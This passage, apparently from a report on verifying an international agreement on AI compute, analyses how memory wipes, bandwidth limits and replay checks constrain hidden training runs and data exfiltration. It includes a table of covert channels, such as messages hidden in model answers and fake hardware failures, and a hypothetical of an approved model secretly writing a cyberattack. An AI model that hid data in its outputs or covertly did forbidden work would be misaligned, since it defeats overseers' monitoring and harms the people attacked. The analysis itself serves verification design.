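Memory wipes can make up for imprecise accounts. With a wipe every week, the hidden run on 10,000 chips could perform only 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations before it lost its progress. To continue, it would have to save its state somewhere, which takes at least 10 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. Moving this state out of the building would take about 500 years at 5 kilobits a second, or 23 days through messages in the model's answers at 40 megabits a second. The wipe would therefore stop the run even with approximate replay, as long as it reached every place where the state could be stored.

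Smaller projects are harder to stop. A cheater who only wants to adapt an approved model may need to save a few hundred megabytes, and a cluster has many places where that much could survive a wipe. The time it takes to get a result out also depends far more on its size than on the computing behind it:

| Route | 256-bit key | 10-kilobyte program | One-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs, approximate replay (40 Mbit/s) | 6 microseconds | 2 milliseconds | 2.3 days |
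| Model outputs, exact replay of samples (72 megabytes a day) | 0.04 seconds | 12 seconds | 38 years |
| Physical leaks held to 5 kbit/s | 0.05 seconds | 16 seconds | 51 years |
| Fake hardware failures (1,248 bits a day) | 5 hours | 64 days | 17 million years |

The program in the middle column could be a cyberattack that an approved model secretly wrote to use against another country's computers. The model might need only a few hours on a handful of chips, too little to show up in the accounts, and it would need no extra memory. Of the checks described here, only taps and replay inside the cluster could expose such a job, and only if the sample included it.

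These defences are therefore better suited to enforcing a ban on large training runs than to preventing every forbidden use. Large-scale hidden training needs many chips, weeks of time and terabytes of state, each of which the Verifier can check. Monitoring can at most limit how often forbidden uses happen, so negotiators would have to decide how many a year they could tolerate. If a single one would be a disaster, the agreement would also have to keep any model capable of it out of the data centre.
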